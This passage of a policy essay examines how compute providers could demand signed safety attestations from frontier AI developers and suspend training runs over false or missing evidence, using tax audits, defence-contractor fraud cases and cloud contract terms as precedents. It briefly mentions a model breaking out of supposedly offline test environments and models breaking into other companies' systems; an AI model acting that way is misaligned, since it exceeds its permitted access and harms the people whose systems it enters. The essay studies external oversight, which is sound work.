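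Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, and said they had too little evidence to compare signing with not signing at all. They mention one American field test in which adding a signature box to the start of a form raised the sales that vendors declared, and a test in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt didn't help.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether declarations change behaviour. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Some made no declaration, and the rest made one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect.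 Experts couldn't reliably predict which oaths would work.

A declaration with the right wording can make individuals somewhat more honest in the minutes after they make it. A company's attestation is very different. Lawyers draft the text, several people supply the facts, and the executive who signs may sincerely believe something false, as Anthropic believed that its test environments were offline. An oath doesn't correct such mistakes. A compute provider should therefore expect little from solemn wording, and it can put the signature anywhere in the document.

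### Income that somebody else reports

The evidence is different when signed statements are backed by audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent some people in both groups a letter warning of an audit. Some letters said an audit was certain and others gave it a 50% chance.

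In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority. The audits found that taxpayers had left out only about 0.3% of this income. For income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment, the figure was about 42%, which is probably too low because auditors don't find everything. The same law and penalties applied to both kinds of income, but the authority already had another record only of the first kind.

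Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither affected income that third parties reported, which was already almost entirely correct.

This experiment has a stronger design than most of the evidence on attestations, and it suggests that a provider should focus its checks on statements it can't compare with its own records. The provider can compare the developer's figures for chips and days with its invoices, much as the Danish tax authority can compare a reported salary with the employer's records. It has no such record for a list of past incidents, which is closer to the cash income a plumber reports. Checking the chip and day figures more closely would gain little, but even announcing that the incident list might be checked could make it more accurate.

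The comparison is imperfect because Danish employers usually gain nothing by hiding a salary, while a cloud firm that has invested in a developer may gain from overlooking a problem. The taxpayers also decided alone, whereas a developer that wanted to conceal an incident would need many employees to stay silent. That probably makes a large lie harder for a company than for an individual taxpayer, but it doesn't prevent careless omissions. The 42% figure is also not an estimate of the share of statements in a developer's attestation that would be false.

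### Defence contractors and the price of a false score

American defence contractors are the closest parallel to an AI developer signing a security statement. Since the end of 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that handle sensitive information to meet the 110 security requirements in the NIST SP 800-171 standard. At first, contractors in effect attested that they met the requirements by signing the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and reported that they did not consistently apply the required safeguards. Weaknesses included missing multifactor authentication and poor passwords, which are among the easiest faults to fix.

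From November 2020, contractors had to calculate a score and enter it in a government database. A perfect score is 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the score can fall as low as −203. The Pentagon's rules give a self-assessed score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor produced it.

The company MORSECORP entered a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

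The legal basis was the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the act systematically against false cybersecurity statements. Whistleblowers started all five of these cases:

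| Contractor | Settlement | What the government or whistleblower alleged | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022, $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with security rules | $2.61 million |
| Penn State University | October 2024, $1.25 million | It failed to apply required safeguards and gave misleading dates for doing so | $250,000 |
| MORSECORP | March 2025, $4.6 million | It left a false score in place, among other failures | $851,000 |
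| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025, $8.4 million | Raytheon used a system without the required safeguards on 29 contracts | About $1.5 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025, $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 that didn't describe a real system handling defence data | About $201,000 |

These cases support part of the second view. The government could check the written score against the facts, which it could not have done with a general promise to be secure. The Aerojet case also shows how requiring a signature can help before any regulator is involved. According to the lawsuit, Brian Markus, who ran the company's cybersecurity, refused in 2015 to sign documents stating that it complied, and reported the problem internally. The company dismissed him that September, and he sued.

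The cases can't show how many contractors improved their security because they feared a lawsuit. They also can't show how common false scores are, because whistleblowers and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The threat of penalties alone did not satisfy the Pentagon, which announced an outside certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), while contractors were still assessing themselves. The first version, from 2020, would have required every contractor to pass an outside assessment. After complaints about the cost, the Pentagon decided in 2021 to let contractors with less sensitive information keep assessing themselves.

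The Pentagon's CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. Under the published schedule, outside certificates became a general condition for contracts involving more sensitive information a year later, so it is too early to measure their effect. A certificate lasts three years, but a senior official must still affirm every year that the company complies, so a false affirmation between assessments can lead to a lawsuit.

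### A federal form that lasted 22 months

After hackers got into government networks through a SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered better security for software that civilian agencies buy. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed secure development practices. The government's cybersecurity agency published a common form for these statements in March 2024.

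The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. It covered practices such as separating software build environments, tracking third-party components, and checking for known vulnerabilities. A knowingly false answer could be a crime. A company that couldn't attest to a practice could explain what it did instead and supply a plan to fix the gap. Agencies could accept an outside assessment in place of the signature but didn't have to ask for one.

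In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a change that would have required producers to send supporting evidence and the cybersecurity agency to check some of the statements. President Trump removed those provisions in June. On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome. It said the process had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies may still use the form.

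No public study appears to have measured whether the form made software safer, so calling it "unproven" was fair, but that doesn't mean it failed. The requirement ended before anyone had routinely checked the statements, and the version with checks never took effect. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint cited self-attestation in federal cybersecurity as a precedent for AI, but the government has since dropped that policy.

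The objection about burden applies less to frontier training. Thousands of software producers, many of them small, had to work out what the form required, but a compute provider would ask a few very large developers for a few pages per run. The complaint that signing displaces real security work is more serious. A provider can reduce that risk by asking only for statements an engineer could test, such as whether the training environment has a route to the internet.

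### Few signers, large sums and many witnesses

Penalties that worry a defence contractor are tiny beside the cost of a frontier run. Aerojet's $9 million would pay for between half a day and a day of the example cluster. Suppose the developer finds a route from its training environment to the internet just before handover, and closing it properly would take two weeks. By signing that no route exists, it avoids $126 million to $252 million in idle rent. A purely calculating company would lie if

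saving > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a developer that lied about safety had a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the cost of being exposed would have to exceed $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion to deter the lie. With a one-in-three chance, $380 million to $760 million would be enough. No company calculates this neatly, and a well-known developer would also lose customers, staff and political goodwill. But raising the chance of exposure is much easier than writing a billion-dollar penalty into a contract.

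The False Claims Act would seldom help directly, because it protects public money, which a false statement to a private cloud firm usually doesn't involve. It is also slow. More than four years passed between MORSECORP's false score and its settlement, while the example run lasts 90 days. Any remedy that works during the run has to come from the contract between the provider and the developer.

Developers have many potential witnesses, since hundreds of people may know whether a training environment is really isolated. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not give employees a share of any penalty. Frontier developers pay so well that protection alone may not persuade someone to risk a career there.

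Employees can report a false statement only if they have seen it. If an attestation goes straight from an executive to the provider's lawyers, it might be wrong for months without anyone who knows better seeing it. The provider could therefore require the developer to post each signed statement where the training, testing and security teams can read it, along with the address of someone outside the company who accepts corrections. It could also ask for a second signature from the person who runs the system, who knows more about it than the chief executive and can refuse to sign, as Markus did.

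Random checks would raise the chance of exposure further. Six of the ten lines in the sample attestation need somebody with inside access to confirm them. If an assessor examined two of those six, drawn at random after the executive had signed, a false line among the six would have a one-in-three chance of being checked in any one run. If the developer repeated the same falsehood over four runs, the chance of it being checked at least once would be 80%. The provider should announce in advance that it will make these checks, as the Danish authority did with its letters, so that the developer corrects any false statement before signing.

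There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Danish experiment with them, in which one group faced checks and another did not. But the prospect of an outside reader may already have helped once. While collecting transcripts to show METR, Anthropic found the break-in that its own search had missed.

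## Acting on missing, false or lapsed evidence

An assessor reading a developer's logs may find a break-in that the developer left off its signed list. The provider then has to decide what to do about a run that is already using 100,000 chips. It can switch them off, but most faults don't justify that, and a provider with no milder response will probably do nothing.

### Matching the response to the fault

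Heim and colleagues mention several responses short of cutting a customer off. A provider can slow access until an approval arrives, turn off one job, reduce computing power or charge a fine. The table sets out a possible scale. The provider and customer choose the "expert" from outside both companies when they sign the contract.

| Response | Fault that would justify it | Developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|
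| Request for correction | A wrong date or a missing annex | A written reply is enough |
| Deadline | A lapsed certificate, or no answer to a request | A senior manager at the provider can allow more time |
| No further capacity | A missed deadline, or no sign-off for the next stage | The expert decides within five days, and the current allowance keeps running |
| Reduced capacity | A false statement that affects one activity, such as tests in which the model runs software | The expert decides within three days |
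| Suspension, with the checkpoint saved | A false statement about a serious danger in the run, or a refusal to stop at an agreed limit | The expert decides within 48 hours, and the halt stands meanwhile |
| Termination | A deliberate lie about a serious danger, or a fault still unrepaired after 30 days of suspension | Full arbitration before the provider gives the chips to anyone else |
| Report to a regulator | A probable breach of the law, or danger to the public | The developer can attach its own account but can't block the report |

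The right response also depends on who found the fault and what the developer knew. Punishing a fault that the developer reports as harshly as a knowingly false attestation would discourage reporting. Suppose the training environment turns out to have a route to the internet. If the developer finds the route, closes it and tells the provider within 72 hours, a corrected attestation is enough. If an assessor finds it, the provider could switch off the machines on which the model runs software until the developer has closed the route. If the executive knew about the route when signing the attestation, the provider has grounds to end the contract.

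Lapsed evidence is usually the mildest problem. If a security certificate expires in April because the auditor is late, the protections are probably the same as they were in March. But a developer may let a certificate lapse because it expects to fail the next audit, so the provider should ask the auditor what caused the delay.

Reporting comes last in the table because it can lead to penalties that the provider doesn't control, but the provider shouldn't always leave it until last. If a model has broken into another company's systems, the authorities may need to know that day, even if the provider lets the run continue.

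Appeals have to be fast. In British construction, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. A similar arrangement for training runs would need much shorter deadlines, because 28 days is nearly a third of the example run.

Heim and colleagues judged that a provider can easily revoke a customer's access but can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A developer may train its next model and serve its current one to millions of people from the same account, so revoking access could cut those people off too. The contract should therefore limit a suspension to the machines reserved for the training run, and the developer should label its machines by use so that the provider can switch off one group without stopping the rest.

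A suspension would normally start with a call to the developer's named contact, who can stop the run at any hour. The developer's software then saves a checkpoint and stops, and the provider keeps the storage running to preserve the weights. If the provider has to cut off the chips without warning, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint, which is at most a little over two hours if it saves 1,000 checkpoints over the run.

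### What a halt costs

At the prices Denain and Wu assume for an older chip, renting computing power equal to the example cluster's would cost $9 million to $18 million a day. Tunguz, an investor who follows the rental market, reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's newer B200, which is close to the chip in the example, cost $4.95 an hour, up from $2.31 six weeks earlier. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, put the median posted price of the newest chips at $5.45 in November, although that group includes a cheap gaming chip. Google has a contract for a cluster of about the example's size. It is renting about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

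| Source of the price | Per chip-hour | One day, 100,000 chips | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 rental, April 2026 (Tunguz) | $4.95 | $11.9 million | $166 million |
| Median posted price, November 2026 (Sarı) | $5.45 | $13.1 million | $183 million |
| Google's contract with SpaceX (The Decoder) | about $11.50 | $27.5 million | $385 million |

The contract price may be unusually high because it covers supporting infrastructure as well as chips, and because Google wanted the capacity at short notice. I use the middle figure below.

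The delay may cost the developer more than the rent. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $258 million in sales.

For the largest developers, however, one idle cluster doesn't stop research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, about $54 million a day. A company of that size could lose the example cluster and still have about three-quarters of its research computing. It might also be able to resume the suspended run on another provider's chips, since it holds the checkpoint.

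### Who pays for idle chips

Under the big supply agreements, the developer mostly pays for a halt. According to Sean, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes the difference. These minimums apply over seven to ten years, so if a provider stopped billing during a two-week halt, the developer would probably have to spend the money later.

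But these contracts also make it risky for the provider to act. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered. If Microsoft withheld a cluster because a safety document was missing, Anthropic could argue that Microsoft had failed to deliver and cancel that part of the order, unless the contract provided otherwise. If Amazon suspended a run over a paperwork requirement and an arbitrator later found that it had no right to, Amazon could put a $110 billion commitment at risk.

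Sean calculates that Amazon's share of these commitments equals about 19% of the order backlog its cloud business reported in September. Few managers would endanger that business over a disputed test result, especially at a firm that owns part of the developer. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite similarly argued in 1992 that a government regulator whose only sanction is closing a company will seldom use it, and that companies know this. Smaller sanctions make the regulator's threats more believable because it is more willing to impose them.

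A compute provider could charge a developer a modest fine for missing, false or lapsed evidence, but American courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the loss the parties could expect. The provider could also charge for the extra examination that a false statement makes necessary. Withholding chips for the next stage of training is more effective, because it doesn't affect the developer until the current allowance runs out, which gives it time to correct the fault.

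### What cloud contracts already allow

Standard cloud terms already let providers suspend customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026. ConductAtlas' *Immediate Account Suspension Authority* summarises the grounds on which AWS can suspend any or all services as soon as it gives notice. They include a security risk, possible harm to other customers, possible legal liability, fraud, a material breach of the agreement and non-payment. AWS must reasonably determine that one of these applies.

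A customer that AWS suspends has few protections. ConductAtlas notes that AWS doesn't have to give the customer time to fix the problem first, restore service by any date or submit to an independent review. The customer still owes fees during the suspension and gets no service credits for it. AWS "may elect not to bill" for the period after suspension unless it reinstates the account, so a customer that fixes the problem and returns could owe more than one that leaves.

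The other two large cloud providers have had somewhat milder suspension rules in recent versions of their standard terms. Google has given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspending them, though it can suspend them immediately in an emergency. Microsoft has limited suspensions to the part of the service where the problem lies and to the time the problem lasts.

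None of these terms makes safety evidence a condition of training. AWS could call a false attestation a material breach only if the attestation were part of the agreement. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which probably override many of the standard terms. A provider therefore needs specific clauses on safety evidence, and the developer has good reason to want them too, because the standard terms give it no way to appeal.

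For the example run, they might read:

1. **Truth.** The Developer states that every line of the attestation is true on the day it signs, and that the people named there have confirmed the lines about their own work.
2. **Updates.** If the Developer learns that a line was false or is no longer true, it will tell the Provider within 72 hours and say what it has done about it.
3. **Withholding.** If a listed document is missing at handover, the Provider may keep the chips until it arrives. Capacity that it withholds for this reason counts as delivered.
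4. **Suspension.** The Provider may suspend this reservation, but no other service, for a fault listed in the annex. It will give 24 hours' notice unless an assessor confirms an immediate danger. The suspension ends after three days unless the expert renews it.
5. **Rent.** The Developer pays rent during a suspension. If the expert finds that the Provider had no grounds, the Provider refunds the rent and extends the reservation by the days lost.
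6. **Good faith.** The Provider owes nothing else for a mistaken suspension if it followed this procedure and believed the evidence in front of it. It loses this protection if it acted for a commercial reason.
7. **Use of idle chips.** During a suspension, the Provider will not use the chips for its own models or rent them to the Developer's competitors.

The refund in clause 5 gives the provider a reason to be careful but is small enough that it can still suspend a run. Without the refund, the provider could stop a customer's run on a weak suspicion at no expense to itself. If it suspends the run for three days when it is 70% sure that a statement is false, it has a 30% chance of having to refund about $39 million. The expected cost is about $12 million, or 1% of the rent for the whole run. If the provider were also liable for the developer's lost sales, it would probably never suspend a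 run.

Clause 7 addresses the temptation for a compute provider with a competing model to suspend a customer's training run on safety grounds, since a suspension slows a rival and frees chips. In May 2026, Elon Musk explained why SpaceX had wanted a short lease with Anthropic. Parameter reported that he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 at one of the sites where Anthropic was renting capacity.

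Such a provider may not need a safety reason to take back its cluster. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the 90-day notice clause in the SpaceX agreements puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May 2027. A provider with the same terms could give notice in January and take back the example cluster in April, a month into the run, without facing an appeal. The contract should bar both sides from using the ordinary notice clause to end a reservation during a run.

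### Where frontier models train

A clause in a rental contract offers no protection when a developer trains on its own chips. No public dataset appears to record how much frontier training uses owned versus rented chips, but two rough counts are possible.

The first is by company.

| Developer | Where its training chips come from | Who would check its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mostly Google | Google |
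| Meta | Mostly Meta | Meta |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Several providers |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller firms | Several providers |

Three of the five developers are their own compute providers. Grok 5, for example, was training on SpaceX's own Colossus II in May, according to the company's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). None of the five now rents from only one provider, although OpenAI did until 2025, when Microsoft's exclusive right to host it ended. Developers that own compute also rent it. Google rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX to serve business customers, according to The Decoder.

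The second count is by operations. Five large training runs behind models from 2025 and 2026 have outside estimates, which total about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

| Supply of chips | Models | Share of the operations |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the developer | Grok 3, Grok 4 | 39% |
| Rented from one provider | GPT-4.5 | 3% |
| Developer rents from several providers | Claude Opus 4, probably Mythos 5 | 59% |

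The percentages in the second table are rough. One uncertain estimate, for the model that is probably Mythos 5, makes up more than half the total. The table also includes no models from Google or Meta, so the true share of training on owned chips is probably higher than 39%. By either count, a large part of frontier training runs on owned chips, where no rental contract applies.

Anthropic is an example of a developer that spreads its computing across several suppliers. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. No supplier accounts for more than about 31% of its commitments to its four main cloud suppliers. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software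 that assigns work to different chips and clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one of them.

### A provider that asks alone

That software also makes it easier to leave a demanding provider. If only Amazon required safety evidence, Anthropic could train its next model on Google's chips and use Amazon's to serve customers. Amazon would still receive its minimum payments but would have no influence over the training run. The commercial loss would come at the next negotiation, when Anthropic could choose a supplier that required less evidence.

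The risk of losing a developer to another provider depends on the market. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. In such a shortage, a developer that leaves may not find another cluster, so even a provider acting alone can insist on some conditions. Once supply catches up, the developer can switch providers again.

A developer can supply a published framework, a certificate and a few signed pages with little effort, and seems very unlikely to move a billion-dollar run to avoid doing so. A provider that demands the right to stop the run halfway through is much more likely to lose the customer. A provider acting alone could therefore start by requiring the documents and reserving the right to withhold later stages, then add a right to full suspension once other providers have similar terms.

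### Finding a run that several providers share

A developer can also divide a run so that no provider sees all of it. To keep each provider's share below a threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would have to split the example run evenly among eight providers. With only three, each would still host about 2.6 × 10^26. A smaller run can be hidden with fewer providers. Suppose a company rents 12,000 of the example chips from each of three providers for 90 days. Each provider hosts about 9.4 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, while the total is 2.8 × 10^26.

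Splitting pre-training across providers is technically hard because the machines must constantly exchange data, but dividing a run by phase is much easier. A developer can pre-train a model with one provider, copy a few terabytes of weights to another and do the reinforcement learning there. The second provider might see only a medium-sized job.

Egan and Heim, in their know-your-customer scheme, wanted providers to cooperate against such evasion. In practice, each provider could send a few facts about every large reservation to a neutral record keeper, preferably a public body:

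- the customer's legal name and ultimate owner
- the type and number of chips
- the start and end dates
- the run number, or the checkpoint's fingerprint if the job continues an earlier run
- any suspension or refusal, with the reason and the result of the appeal

The record keeper adds up the chips for each owner and alerts the providers only when the total passes the threshold. In the example, each of the three providers would learn that its customer's combined reservations exceed 10^26 and would ask for an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as that the company serves finished models from three regions. Providers would not see each other's prices or capacity.

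The entry about suspensions is the most useful because, without it, a developer suspended for lying could take its checkpoint to another provider that doesn't know about the lie. It is also the most dangerous because a mistaken suspension could shut a company out of every large cluster at once. The developer should therefore be able to see its entry and reply to it, and the record keeper should delete the entry if an appeal succeeds.

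Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals can share facts about fraud with fairly little legal risk, but agreeing not to supply a customer may be an illegal boycott. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what cloud firms may share under antitrust law. American banks already have stronger protection under a statute that shields them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering. Each provider should also decide for itself how to respond to an alert.

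### When the provider and developer are one company

Shared records would show some of Google's or SpaceX's activity if they reported their own clusters, but neither company would suspend its own training runs. For these companies, someone else has to do each part of the provider's job.

| Provider's task | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Measuring the size of the run | An outside auditor compares chip purchases, electricity bills and the company's internal records of chip use |
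| Reading the evidence | Embedded evaluators or a licensed certifier |
| Releasing the next stage of chips | The head of the company's data centres, who may act only on the evaluators' signature |
| Stopping the run | A regulator or court |

Companies could start the measures in the first three rows voluntarily. Large technology companies already charge internal teams for computing power, so an auditor could examine those records, as well as electricity bills from an outside supplier. But the head of data centres works for the same chief executive as the research team. A bank's compliance officer is in the same position, and has influence mainly because outside examiners inspect the bank and can punish it. Only the measure in the last row can stop a company that has decided to continue, and it requires a law.

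Anthropic Direct falls between the two cases. Outside partners will run the buildings, so they can measure power and cut it off. But they may know little about AI and depend on one tenant. A lease could require them to act on a regulator's order or an evaluator's signed notice, which would give them a provider's powers without requiring their own judgment.

### A duty on every provider

A legal duty on all providers, including those that serve only themselves, would solve several of these problems. A developer could no longer avoid questions by switching providers, and Google and Meta would face the same requirement as firms that rent compute. A provider that withheld chips because the law required it would have a good defence against a claim for breach of contract, and nobody could call similar refusals by several providers a boycott.

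The main objection is that training would move abroad. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Developers could easily avoid a requirement that covered only sites in one country, since they can use a distant cluster almost as easily as a nearby one.

A country with many cloud firms can apply the duty to the company instead of the site. American providers would then have to ask for the same evidence in Norway or the United Arab Emirates as in Texas. The November 2026 licensing rule on chips that serve Chinese companies already applies to data centres outside the United States, so the US government also has some influence over foreign providers that need American chips. Moving to a provider outside that influence would be slow, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

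These obstacles would mostly slow relocation, and they would have little effect on a Chinese developer training on Chinese chips. Over a decade, investors would also compare countries' rules when deciding where to build new data centres, and a government eager for the business could offer to require no evidence.

How many developers would leave depends heavily on the terms. A small team of embedded evaluators adds less than 1% to the cost of a run that takes over $1 billion to rent, which is a poor reason to move staff, weights and contracts to another country. Developers would have a much better reason to move if they risked an open-ended halt, costing $13 million a day, on grounds that nobody had written down. Listing the faults in advance, limiting each suspension to three days and guaranteeing a quick appeal would protect developers from unfair treatment and give them less reason to leave.
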